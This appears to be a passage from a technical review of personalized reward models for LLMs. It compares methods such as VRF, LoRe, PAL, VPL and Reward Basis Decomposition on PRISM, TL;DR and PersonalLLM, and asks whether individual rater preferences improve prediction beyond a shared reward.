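LoRe and PReF predict a rater's choices as if the rater's estimated weights were exact, but after only a few votes those estimates can be far off. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a range. Its method, VRF, converts each of a rater's choices into a bell curve over a 64-dimensional space of tastes. It then combines these curves into one, giving narrower curves more influence, and the combined curve narrows as choices accumulate. Each of the K reward functions has its own curve in the same space. The closer a rater's curve is to a function's curve, the more weight that function gets. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

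VRF also makes less confident predictions when the functions disagree about a pair:

P(rater chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Here μ is the weighted average of the functions' score gaps and s² is their weighted variance. If two functions with equal weight give gaps of +3 and −1, then μ = 1 and s² = 4, and the probability is 0.65 instead of the usual 0.73. The variance moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never changes which response is predicted to win. It can therefore raise accuracy only through its effect on training, where pairs with high variance count for less.

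Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PersonalLLM, which has simulated raters, and on two datasets with human raters, PRISM and TL;DR. They used 623 PRISM raters for training and another 623 as new users. In TL;DR, where people compared summaries of Reddit posts, each group had 20 raters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two groups.

| | Raters | One common reward | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
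| TL;DR, 150 training pairs per rater | human | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | human | 60.1% | 61.8% |

VRF removed about half of the common model's errors on the simulated raters, but only about 4% of them on PRISM.

Even that small gain may not reflect individual tastes. VRF's lead over PAL, its strongest rival on PRISM, was largest when each new rater had supplied only one comparison. A single comparison reveals little about a person's tastes, so this suggests that VRF had learned a better shared preference. Training details also mattered more than using several reward functions instead of one. VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the common model's, when the researchers removed either the adjustment for disagreement between functions or a term that makes the functions differ.

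Lee and colleagues don't report how much accuracy drops when every rater is given the same weights, which would be the clearest check. Eldagla and colleagues ran this check on their own model and found no reliable drop on either PRISM or Community Alignment.

### The values of K side by side

The methods don't agree on one K, and they were not all measuring the same thing.

| Method | Data | Raters | K used | Where accuracy levels off |
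|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PersonalLLM | simulated | picked from 2 to 50, value not given | not reported |
| LoRe | TL;DR, PRISM | human | picked from 2 to 50, value not given | not reported |
| PReF | Attributes | simulated | 8 | not reported |
| PReF | PRISM profiles | simulated | 6 | about 6 |
| VRF | PersonalLLM | simulated | 8 | 8 |
| VRF | TL;DR | human | 8 | 8 |
| VRF | PRISM | human | 12 | 12 |

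Lee and colleagues tested only 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 reward functions. Accuracy was highest with 12, so the true peak could be anywhere from 9 to 15. It declined slightly with more functions, which they attribute to redundant functions or harder training. Because VRF's weights add up to one, 12 functions can represent at most 11 axes of difference. PReF's weights can be negative, so its six functions can represent up to six axes, or five if one function represents the shared preference.

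The result on PRISM is also much less informative than the one on PersonalLLM. VRF's total improvement over a common reward on PRISM was 1.7 points, so the differences between one K and the next are smaller still. K = 12 worked best in that experiment, but this is weak evidence that people differ along 11 axes.

### How PersonalLLM builds its raters

PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight LLMs. Ten existing reward models have scored every response. To simulate a rater, researchers draw ten random non-negative weights that add up to one. The rater's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores, and the rater always chooses the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one.

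This recipe is a reward factorization with K = 10. No matter how many raters a researcher creates, they can differ along at most nine axes, and their weights satisfy exactly the restrictions that LoRe and VRF assume. The simulated raters' choices also contain no randomness, whereas human raters sometimes contradict themselves. A good score on PersonalLLM therefore shows that a method can find a few axes when they exist, but it can't show that people differ along only a few.

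VRF passes this check reasonably well. Its accuracy peaked with eight shared functions (K = 8), close to the number of reward models the data came from, which was ten. Some of those ten may be similar enough to share a function.

A setting called α controls how different the raters are. At α = 0.001, the "very diverse" setting, almost all of a rater's weight falls on one reward model, so the population is close to ten separate types of rater. Success at this setting therefore supports the idea that raters fall into a few types as much as the idea that they vary along a few dimensions. VRF's advantage over a common reward shrinks as raters become more alike, from 4.9 points at α = 0.001 to 4.0 at 0.01 and 1.9 at 0.1.

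Even the very diverse raters agree on most pairs, since a single common reward predicts 90.4% of their choices. The ten reward models evidently tend to score the same responses highest and lowest.

### The LoRe correction

LoRe's results on PRISM initially looked like strong evidence that a few reward functions capture how people differ. Bose and colleagues learned the functions from 643 participants, then estimated weights for another 643 using about four examples per person. LoRe predicted 71% of the new raters' held-out choices, compared with 61% for a single reward function shared by everyone and 59% for PAL. A ten-point gain from about four examples would mean that people's preferences are easy to learn and that a few weights capture most of their differences.

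Eldagla and colleagues then found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses were inserted into the conversation with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them did not reveal the error. The basis functions all converged on the direction that detects the punctuation.

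When both responses were put in the same format, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it was built on. Eldagla and colleagues write that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy in reported accuracy to this formatting bug. The 98% comes from running the released code, but the published figure for PRISM is 71%, so it isn't clear how much the bug raised the published result.

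They also fixed a second error. LoRe has an optional penalty that keeps its functions close to the original reward model's way of scoring. The code had taken the numbers for this penalty from a column of an internal layer of the network instead of from the layer that produces the score.

Lee and colleagues ran LoRe separately with a smaller language model, and the large gain on PRISM disappeared there too.

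| | Common reward → LoRe, in LoRe's paper | Common reward → LoRe, in VRF's paper |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 86.4% → 93.8% | 90.4% → 89.0% |
| TL;DR, 150 training pairs per rater | 63.7% → 66.5% | 60.9% → 61.7% |
| PRISM | 62.5% → 71.0% | 60.1% → 60.0% |

Researchers may not get the best results from a rival method, and the two teams also used different language models and built their pairs differently. The drop on PersonalLLM especially needs an explanation of this kind, because the raters there do fit LoRe's assumptions. PReF had a similar problem in these tests. It predicted 94.4% of choices by the PersonalLLM raters in its training data but only 81.1% for new raters, who had given nine comparisons each. A common reward predicted 90.5% of the new raters' choices. Evidently, even the right kind of model can predict poorly if it estimates each person's weights badly.

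In both re-examinations on PRISM, LoRe does about as well as a reward function that ignores who the rater is, so its ten-point gain should no longer count as evidence that people's preferences differ along a few dimensions.

### Components of response pairs

PCA can also produce basis reward functions, without a record of who voted. For each pair of responses, the analyst subtracts the list of numbers a language model produces for the rejected response from the list for the chosen one. PCA then finds the main directions in these differences, and each direction can serve as a reward function. Researchers call the result a decomposed reward model.

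Such components describe response pairs, not people. Reversing a rater's vote changes the difference d for that pair to −d, but PCA uses products of the entries of d, which stay the same when every entry changes sign. So unless the analyst first subtracts the average difference, replacing all the votes with coin flips would give exactly the same components. If the analyst does subtract it, the votes affect the components only through that average, which reflects what raters have in common.

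For example, the responses in a dataset might differ by three units in length and one unit in caution, with no correlation between the two. The length component would then account for nine times as much variation as the caution component, even if no rater cared about length and raters disagreed only about caution. A developer uses a person's choices only later, to estimate that person's weight for each component. The components may work well as φ for that purpose, but we can't count them to find out how many axes separate the raters.

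The labels that Shenfeld and colleagues gave to PReF's functions have a similar limitation. They applied PCA to the φ scores of the responses in Attributes and had GPT-4 describe how the responses at the two ends of each component differed. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits they had given the simulated raters. Since φ came from the raters' votes, this match shows that PReF picked up real preferences. But the share of variation that each component explains depends on how much the responses vary, so raters don't necessarily disagree strongly about a component with a long bar in the chart. Ranking axes by disagreement would require PCA on the individual deviations.

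## Do raters fall into a few types?

Reward factorization lets each rater have any blend of the basis reward functions. A simpler possibility is that each rater's preferences follow only one of them. Everyone would then belong to one of K types, and a developer could offer a few presets instead of sliders.

If raters fell into a few types, it would also be easy to adapt a model to new users. Suppose half of all raters have a length weight of +1 and half have −1. Each vote between two equally good answers that differ in length by one unit changes the odds between the two types by a factor of 2.7. A lead of three votes for longer answers makes it 95% likely that the rater's weight is +1, and a typical rater with that weight reaches this lead in six or seven votes. If weights could take any value, the estimate of a rater's weight after seven votes would still have a standard error of about 0.85.

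### Clusters without gaps

Clustering programs return groups whether or not types exist. K-means, a common method, assigns each rater to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose raters' length weights are spread evenly from −1 to +1. With two groups, K-means splits the range at zero, and the group averages are −0.5 and +0.5. These two groups account for 75% of the variation in weights. Three groups account for 89% and four for 94%. The groups would look like types in a plot with one colour per group, even though the two-group split puts a rater at +0.05 with one at +0.9 and not with one at −0.05, whose weight is much closer.

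A claim to have found types should therefore pass three tests. First, the same groups should appear in a new sample of raters. Second, knowing a rater's group should help predict that rater's new choices. Groups that come from chance patterns fail both tests, but slices of an even spread can pass them, so the third test is whether the groups are more than such slices. For the evenly spread raters described above, k-means would split any large sample in two near zero, and the two halves would differ in taste.

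To tell whether raters fall into types or vary continuously, we need to compare two models, each with K reward functions. One would assign each rater a single function, and the other would allow each rater a blend. If the types are real, the first model should predict new choices at least as well as the second, and better for raters who have cast few votes.

### One round of expectation–maximization

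A mixture model doesn't have to place each rater firmly in one group. It gives rater u's choices the probability

P(choices of u) = Σₖ πₖ Πᵢ Pₖ(choice i).

Here πₖ is the share of raters of type k, and Pₖ(choice i) is the probability that a rater of that type would make u's i-th choice. The formula multiplies the probabilities of u's choices within each type, then averages over the types because we don't know u's type.

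Expectation–maximization (EM) fits this model by alternating between guessing the raters' types and re-estimating what each type prefers. In this example, four raters each compare five pairs of equally good answers. We start by guessing that the two types are equally common, and that type 1 chooses the longer answer 60% of the time and type 2 chooses it 40% of the time.

| Rater | Longer answers chosen | Probability of type 1, first round | Probability of type 1, final |
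|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.77 | over 0.99 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.23 | under 0.01 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

In the expectation step, each longer answer a rater chose multiplies the odds of type 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each shorter one divides them by 1.5. Rater A's odds are 1.5⁵ = 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.88.

In the maximization step, each rater counts towards a type in proportion to these probabilities. The four probabilities for type 1 add up to 2, so its share of the raters stays at one half, and it receives the equivalent of 10 votes. Of these, 0.88 × 5 + 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1 = 7.7 are for longer answers, so the new estimate for type 1 is 77%. By symmetry, the estimate for type 2 is 23%. The next round gives 89% and 11%, and the estimates settle at 90% and 10%.

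If we add one rater who chose the longer answer twice and one who chose it three times, the six raters are spread evenly from 0 to 5. EM still returns two types, which choose the longer answer 78% and 22% of the time. It gives the rater with three longer choices a 78% chance of belonging to the first type. If everyone had cast ten times as many votes at the same rates, that probability would be almost 100%. Confident assignments therefore don't show that raters fall into types, because having many votes per rater is enough to produce them.

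The result can also depend on the starting guess. If both types start at the same percentage, every rater gets a probability of 0.5 for each type, and the types never separate. Analysts therefore run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit. With language model responses, each Pₖ comes from a reward model, so the maximization step trains K reward models on all the votes, with the votes weighted differently for each model.

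### What pairwise votes can't reveal

If each rater votes only once, we may not be able to tell whether types exist, even with unlimited raters. A population in which half the raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time produces the same totals as one in which everyone chooses it 50% of the time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous votes also don't reveal the average reward. If 60% of raters choose the first answer, everyone might score it 0.4 higher than the second, or half might score it 3 higher and half 1.1 lower, for an average lead of 0.95.

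Several votes from each rater show whether the same people keep choosing longer answers, but may not show whether raters fall into types. Suppose each rater votes on three pairs of the same kind. Two equally large types that choose the longer answer 73% and 27% of the time would produce the same results as raters whose probabilities are spread evenly from about 10% to 90%. With a fourth vote, the results would differ slightly. The share of raters who choose two longer and two shorter answers would be 23.2% with two types and 24.6% with an even spread. That gap would reach two standard errors only with roughly 4,000 raters.

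In *Direct preference optimization with unobserved preference heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) propose a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that uses expectation-maximization (EM) to find hidden types of raters. DPO trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that when groups have systematically different preferences, pairwise votes can mix those preferences in ways that nobody can separate without further structure. They therefore recommend three-way comparisons.

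Asking each rater to rank three responses can reveal a split that single pairwise votes miss. Suppose three equally good answers are long, medium and short, one unit apart, and raters again have length weights of +1 or −1. Anonymous votes on any two answers split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But if each rater ranks all three, by choosing the best and then the better of the other two, 25.5% produce the order long, medium, short and another 25.5% produce the reverse. If nobody cared about length, each of the six orders would appear 16.7% of the time. PRISM's scores contain such rankings, but researchers usually break them into pairs.

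*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) suggests that some raters might consider two responses equal but have to choose one because the form has no option for a tie. Their votes would then look like disagreement even if they had no lasting difference in taste.

### PAL's prototypes

PAL learns a small number of prototypes, each an ideal point in a space of responses. It places every rater at a weighted average of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If one prototype's ideal length is 100 words and another's is 400, a rater with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 325 words. Raters fall into types only if nearly every rater has almost all their weight on a single prototype, so the number of prototypes is not a count of types.

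PAL's advantage over a common reward is small or absent. Lee and colleagues found that it predicted 0.7 points more of the choices in PRISM than a common reward did. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on subsets of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Earlier researchers had selected these subsets to be difficult and highly personal. PAL did much worse than a common reward on them, although the common reward may have benefited from training on the unselected data. The table gives held-out accuracy for PAL and for VPL, a method that describes raters with learned codes.

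| Data | Tested by | One common reward | PAL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | Lee and colleagues | 90.4% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| TL;DR, 150 training pairs per rater | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.8% | 59.2% |
| PRISM, selected | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 63.3% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, selected | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 67.2% | 57.3% | 58.1% |

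On PersonalLLM, whose very diverse raters nearly form ten types, both methods also did worse than a single reward shared by all raters. Their poor results elsewhere therefore don't rule out types.

### Why VPL's codes collapse

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require the analyst to choose a number of types. One network, the encoder, turns a rater's past choices into a short list of numbers, called a code, with a bell curve around it to represent uncertainty. A second network, the decoder, uses the code to score responses for that rater. If raters fall into types, their codes should form separate clusters.

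Training maximizes the log-probability of each rater's choices minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the rater's bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. This penalty is zero if every rater gets the standard curve, but then the code contains no information about the rater. An informative code is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability by more than the penalty it adds.

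With few votes per rater, a code often improves predictions too little to offset its divergence penalty. A one-number code with mean 1 and variance 0.25 has a divergence of 0.82. Knowing that a rater has a length weight of +1 raises the log-probability by about 0.11 per vote, and only when the two answers are otherwise equally good. If β is 1 and training adds up the gains from a rater's votes, it takes at least eight such votes for the total gain to exceed the penalty.

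Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's codes can stop carrying information about raters, a failure known as posterior collapse. VPL then works like a single reward shared by all raters. When they trained VPL on a simple dataset called Pets, in which all raters answer the same prompt and prefer different animals, the codes formed two clear groups. But all the raters' codes merged into one cluster on datasets with varied prompts and two or four built-in types of rater, who valued qualities such as honesty or helpfulness.

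Their two explanations are that noisy choices about complicated texts make it hard for the encoder to learn stable codes, and that the decoder can already predict many choices from the text alone.

They test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a rater's pairs, which creates an imaginary rater with opposite tastes. A working encoder should give the two raters different codes. On Pets, an encoder based on a 3-billion-parameter language model gave them means with opposite signs, while one based on an 8-billion-parameter model gave them the same code. The data were the same, so whether the types showed up depended on the model, and a single cluster of codes is therefore no evidence that raters are alike.

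Kim and Kim use the same idea to reduce collapse. Their method penalizes the encoder unless the codes of a rater and their imaginary opposite have opposite means. They report that this makes the codes more informative and improves predictions. But the penalty makes the encoder respond to how people vote, which would be just as useful if tastes varied continuously.

### Groups in recent studies

None of the recent studies of real raters described here compares its groups with a continuous model of the same size, so at most they could show that the groups recur or help predict choices.

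Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, looked for groups among 21 of the raters in TL;DR. They describe a variant of EM that assigns each rater to only the group whose reward model best explains their votes. In the experiment, they learned 16 numbers to represent each rater, used these to divide the raters into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model shared by all the raters.

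The gain is very small, and they don't report margins of error or the common model's accuracy within each group. One group's choices may have been easier to predict. All three models were barely better than guessing. The common reward that Lee and colleagues trained on TL;DR with a different language model did much better, so improving the common model seems to matter far more than dividing the raters.

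The similarities between raters were not stable either. With lists of eight numbers, Shashidhar and colleagues highlight raters 8 and 9 (similarity 0.80) and raters 1 and 4 (0.77). With lists of 16, they highlight raters 3 and 5 (0.45) and raters 5 and 15 (0.41). If the lists of eight numbers were random, we would expect about one of the 210 possible pairs of raters to have a similarity of at least 0.80.

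P-GenRM is a language model that reads a user's past choices, describes what they seem to want in the current conversation and scores responses against that description. Zhang, Lin and colleagues converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and used K-means to group them into 50 clusters, which they call user prototypes. They chose 50 because a PCA curve showed little gain from using more, and accuracy fell slightly with 100. The curve measures variation among machine-written descriptions, and one person's descriptions can fall into several clusters, so 50 is not an estimate of the number of rater types.

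P-GenRM can judge a response by averaging several scores based on the user's own history with scores based on similar users from the same cluster. Averaging more scores alone raises accuracy, so a fair comparison uses the same total number of scores with and without those from similar users.

| Scores averaged | PRISM, selected | Chatbot Arena, selected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from the user's own history | 65.8% | 73.6% |
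| 4 own, 4 from similar users | 66.2% | 73.7% |
| 16 own | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| 8 own, 8 from similar users | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| 8 from similar users only | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Replacing half of the user's own scores with those of similar users improved performance by 0.1 to 1.0 points, but the individual figures had standard errors of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Using only similar users' scores lowered performance by about seven or eight points. If the clusters were types whose members wanted the same things, similar users' histories should have worked about as well as the user's own. The small gain is also consistent with a continuous spread of preferences, because P-GenRM picks the most similar users within a cluster, and they would have similar tastes even if there were no types.

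### Differences in strength

Raters can differ without forming types or even preferring different responses. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mixed logit model, which economists use to describe consumers whose tastes vary. The probability of choosing the first response is the average of σ(β × Δr) over a distribution of β, where Δr is the difference in reward between the two responses and β measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. Because β is always positive, every rater ranks the responses in the same order, and raters differ only in how consistently they choose the one with the higher reward.

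MixDPO estimates the spread of β during training. The spread was generally larger on PRISM and Community Alignment than on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Imai and colleagues interpret the spread as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. But MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison, regardless of which rater made the comparison, so a mix of easy and hard questions could widen the spread as much as a mix of decisive and indecisive people.

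The effect on the trained models was also uneven. GPT-4-Turbo compared their responses with those of a model that hadn't been trained on preferences. On PRISM, the larger of two models won 51% of these comparisons after ordinary DPO, and 60% or 62% after MixDPO, depending on the shape assumed for the distribution. On Anthropic HH, the shape that had done best on PRISM lowered the same model's win rate from 69% to 58%. These win rates measure the quality of the responses, not whether MixDPO predicts individual raters' choices.

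### Seven readers of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers suggestive but far from conclusive evidence that readers fall into clusters. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then an overall favourite. They could not choose a tie. On average, two readers agreed on the favourite 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

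To understand the disagreement, the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each reader, estimating how much each of the five qualities counted towards the overall choice. Readers 1 and 3 relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while readers 4 and 7 gave weight to most of the qualities. A second analysis measured how often each reader's verdict on a quality matched their overall choice, and it also grouped reader 1 with reader 3 and reader 4 with reader 7.

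The two analyses use the same choices by the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that the groups would appear again in new data. Each regression also estimates six numbers from only 60 overall choices. Readers may have decided which story they liked and then credited it with particular qualities, in which case the weights would partly reflect how they filled in the form. The researchers call the clusters exploratory and say they are not archetypes for a wider population. Asking the same readers about new stories would test whether their weights predict new choices. Finding out whether anyone falls between the clusters would require many more readers.

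## Does knowing the individual improve prediction beyond the shared preference?

Whether raters differ along axes or fall into types, a description of one rater's tastes should help predict choices the rater hasn't made yet. To test this, an analyst fits preferences to some of a rater's choices and predicts the rest in three ways: with the shared preference, with the rater's own fitted preferences, and with another rater's fitted preferences.

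Suppose three quarters of raters have a length weight of +1 and the rest have −1, and every pair contains two equally good answers that differ in length by one unit. The average weight is +0.5, so the shared preference always picks the longer answer, which matches 61.6% of votes. A rater's own weight matches 73.1% of their votes. A random stranger's weight matches only 55.8%, because the stranger has the opposite taste three times out of eight.

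In this example, knowing the individual improves prediction by 11.5 points over the shared preference. The gap between using a rater's own weight and a stranger's is 17.3 points, so reporting only that gap would exaggerate the benefit. With few votes, a rater's own estimated weights can predict better than a stranger's but worse than the shared preference. The weights then contain some information about the rater, but not enough to make up for their estimation errors.

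The stranger test can also mislead when a model reads people's histories as text, because a stranger's history is usually about different topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect with a model that uses six items from a user's history to help sort news articles into 15 categories. Swapping in a random stranger's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the user's own history raised it by only 2.3 points over a model trained from the start without histories. Most of the drop seems to have come from topic, since lists of six category labels, with no article text, reproduced 86% of it. When the stranger's history was similar to the user's, the user's own was 3.2 points better for users in the training data and 0.65 points better for new users, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

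Sorting news differs from choosing between responses, but PRISM has the same problem because its raters wrote their own prompts. A convincing test therefore needs to compare the individual predictions with those of a common model trained on the same data without individual information, and preferably also with predictions based on strangers' histories that cover similar topics.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

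Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate what raters share from what is individual. An existing reward model, Skywork, turns response y to prompt x into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). Rater u's reward is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δᵤ),

where V holds K basis directions, and w̄ and δᵤ are the common and individual weights. Vw̄ is the shared direction, and V(w̄ + δᵤ) is the rater's own direction.

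RBD fits all of these together by minimizing the average prediction error plus two penalties:

λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖Vδᵤ‖² over raters).

The penalties are separate because w̄ is fitted to thousands of votes, while each δᵤ is fitted to only one rater's votes. A single penalty light enough for w̄ could let each δᵤ fit noise. Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10 by checking accuracy on a validation set. If every rater has cast the same number of votes, the penalty on a deviation is 1,000 times heavier than the penalty on the shared direction, relative to the error on the votes used to fit each.

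On 200 raters from Community Alignment, setting every δᵤ to zero after fitting changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, hiding the histories from a model trained to use them made the gain from those histories look like 4.8 points instead of 2.3. Removing δᵤ after fitting could exaggerate the value of individual information in the same way, but it showed no gain here. A rater's own direction also did no better than another rater's on either Community Alignment or PRISM.

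The heavy penalty might have suppressed real differences between raters, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the test with nine penalty strengths (λ_δ) from 0 to 16 and found no gain at any of them. The smallest nonzero value was 1, but their earlier tuning had included 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and accuracy barely varied. They also found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

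They then tested RBD on new raters by fitting V and w̄ to 140 raters, freezing them, and estimating only δᵤ for each of the other 60. The shared direction predicted 66.6% of the new raters' held-out choices, compared with 63.8% for Skywork. Adapting that direction to each rater didn't improve the predictions.

| Pairs from each new rater | Accuracy after adapting | Change from the shared direction |
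|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Each choice yields three pairs, so five pairs can come from as few as two choices. It's not surprising that so little information made predictions worse. The result with 50 pairs is more informative, because that is about as many as a patient user might provide.

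### Could RBD have found differences?

RBD detected no individual differences, but this would mean little if it could never detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested it on preferences they had planted.

One test used 60 simulated raters, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, covering both extremes of every quality, and all the raters judged pairs from this common pool. If each rater had judged only responses written for them, a single direction that recognized tailored responses could have predicted everyone's choices. With the common pool, raters made opposite choices on 37% of the pairs.

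RBD found these differences easily. In one run, a single direction for all raters predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a rater's own direction predicted 91%. Across four runs, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by an average of 40 points.

But these raters are much easier to model than people. They never choose the response they like less, and the researchers left out pairs that a rater found nearly equal. Their tastes are also exact directions in the same 4,096-number description that RBD uses. The test checks whether RBD can estimate such directions from about 240 pairs per rater, not whether Skywork's numbers capture what people care about. Even under these conditions, for about half of the raters, the estimated direction was closer to another rater's true direction than to their own.

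The other test used real PRISM responses. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers, removed the part along one chosen direction, and added an artificial preference, with one group of raters favouring that direction and the other opposing it. With 15 pairs per rater, held-out accuracy was 0.54 without the artificial preference and about 0.83 with it. Accuracy was 0.88 with a rater's own direction and 0.57 with a single direction fitted to everyone. So the small number of votes in PRISM doesn't prevent RBD from finding a strong individual preference.

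### What the tests leave open

The planted preference in PRISM was very strong. At its weakest, it was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. In 4,096 dimensions, the part of a difference that lies along a random direction is typically 1/64 of that difference's length, so the planted part was about 32 times as large. Making it eight times stronger didn't raise accuracy. RBD's detection limit must be below the weakest preference tested, but Eldagla and colleagues don't report what it is.

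Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it counts only changes in the predicted winner. Like the four raters who split over length, people can differ in how consistently they choose a clearly better answer, even when the best guess for each of them stays the same. Log-likelihood would reflect this difference because it rewards well-calibrated probabilities, but the results for δᵤ report only accuracy.

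A small effect on accuracy could also be hard to detect. If taste for length decided one pair in 50 and the answers in the other pairs were far apart in quality, knowing every rater's taste perfectly would add about half a percentage point. Errors in the estimated tastes would reduce the gain. The ± 0.0019 measures variation between fits, and a different sample of raters could add more.

RBD also gives each rater one fixed direction in Skywork's numerical representation of the text. Someone might like bullet points in instructions but dislike them in personal advice, and RBD can represent this taste only if bullet points already affect Skywork's numbers differently in the two cases. Another reward model might supply more useful numbers. Finally, the 200 Community Alignment raters were sampled from those with English data and at least 50 usable pairs. Including other languages might have added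 raters whose tastes differ more.

### What raters share, and why it is hard to name

Nearly all of RBD's improvement over Skywork came from the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's held-out choices, almost as many as that half's own direction (67.2%). But the shared direction from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than Skywork's 63.6%. Each direction is therefore shared by the raters in one dataset, judging that dataset's prompts and responses.

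To describe the shared direction, the researchers compared it with directions for eleven concepts, such as confidence and formatting. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of texts that differed in that quality, and the researchers averaged the differences between the paired texts' lists of numbers to get the concept's direction. The shared direction resembled seven of the eleven concept directions more than chance would explain, but only weakly. The highest cosine similarity was 0.08, for confidence.

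Even these weak matches depended on which language model wrote the texts. When two models wrote texts from identical prompts for six concepts, the resulting directions were often dissimilar.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Having too few texts doesn't explain why the two models' directions disagree, because directions from separate halves of one model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, the two models' directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of texts looked correct. With the second model's texts, the shared direction was no longer more similar to the diversity direction than chance would explain.

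This would also be a problem for naming individual axes. A researcher who matched an axis to "repetition" might find that raters at one end like or dislike repetition depending on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues suggest reporting which model was used or averaging each concept over several models.

### Written personas

A rater's tastes can also be described in writing. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess which of two responses a user preferred and explain why. They keep the explanations that led to correct guesses, test which sets of them help predict the user's other choices, and have the model turn the best set into a persona. They also select some of the user's past choices as examples. A second model, the judge, can then read the persona, the examples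 or both before predicting new choices.

They tested the method on selected subsets of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the same ones later used to test P-GenRM. The table gives PRISM results for their largest model, with 70 billion parameters. The common reward is the same language model trained on the choices of many users.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no personal information | 54.4% |
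| Judge with demographics | 53.9% |
| Judge with persona | 53.8% |
| Judge with past choices | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 57.0% |
| Common reward | 63.5% |
| Common reward with persona | 64.0% |
| Common reward with persona and past choices | 63.4% |

Adding a person's past choices raised the judge's accuracy by 3.4 points, but adding the persona alone did not improve it. A common reward that used no information about the individual scored almost six points higher than the best personalized judge. One reason for this gap is that Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language model judges disagreed strongly, so an untrained judge was bound to start near 50%.

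The last three rows test whether individual differences matter, because their rewards were learned from the same data with and without personal information. Adding personas changed accuracy by half a point, well within the 1.7-point margin of error. Across three model sizes and both datasets, the best personalized version beat the common reward in three of six cases, and Ryan and colleagues note that all three gains fell within the confidence intervals.

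They also made a comparison with strangers, using written statements rather than choices. Before rating anything, PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that personas generated by the largest model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time, so the personas evidently contain some information about the person. But this comparison doesn't show whether a stranger's persona would have predicted the user's choices just as well. It also doesn't show whether a stranger's past choices would have done so, since a judge might learn from any participant's examples what people in PRISM tend to like.

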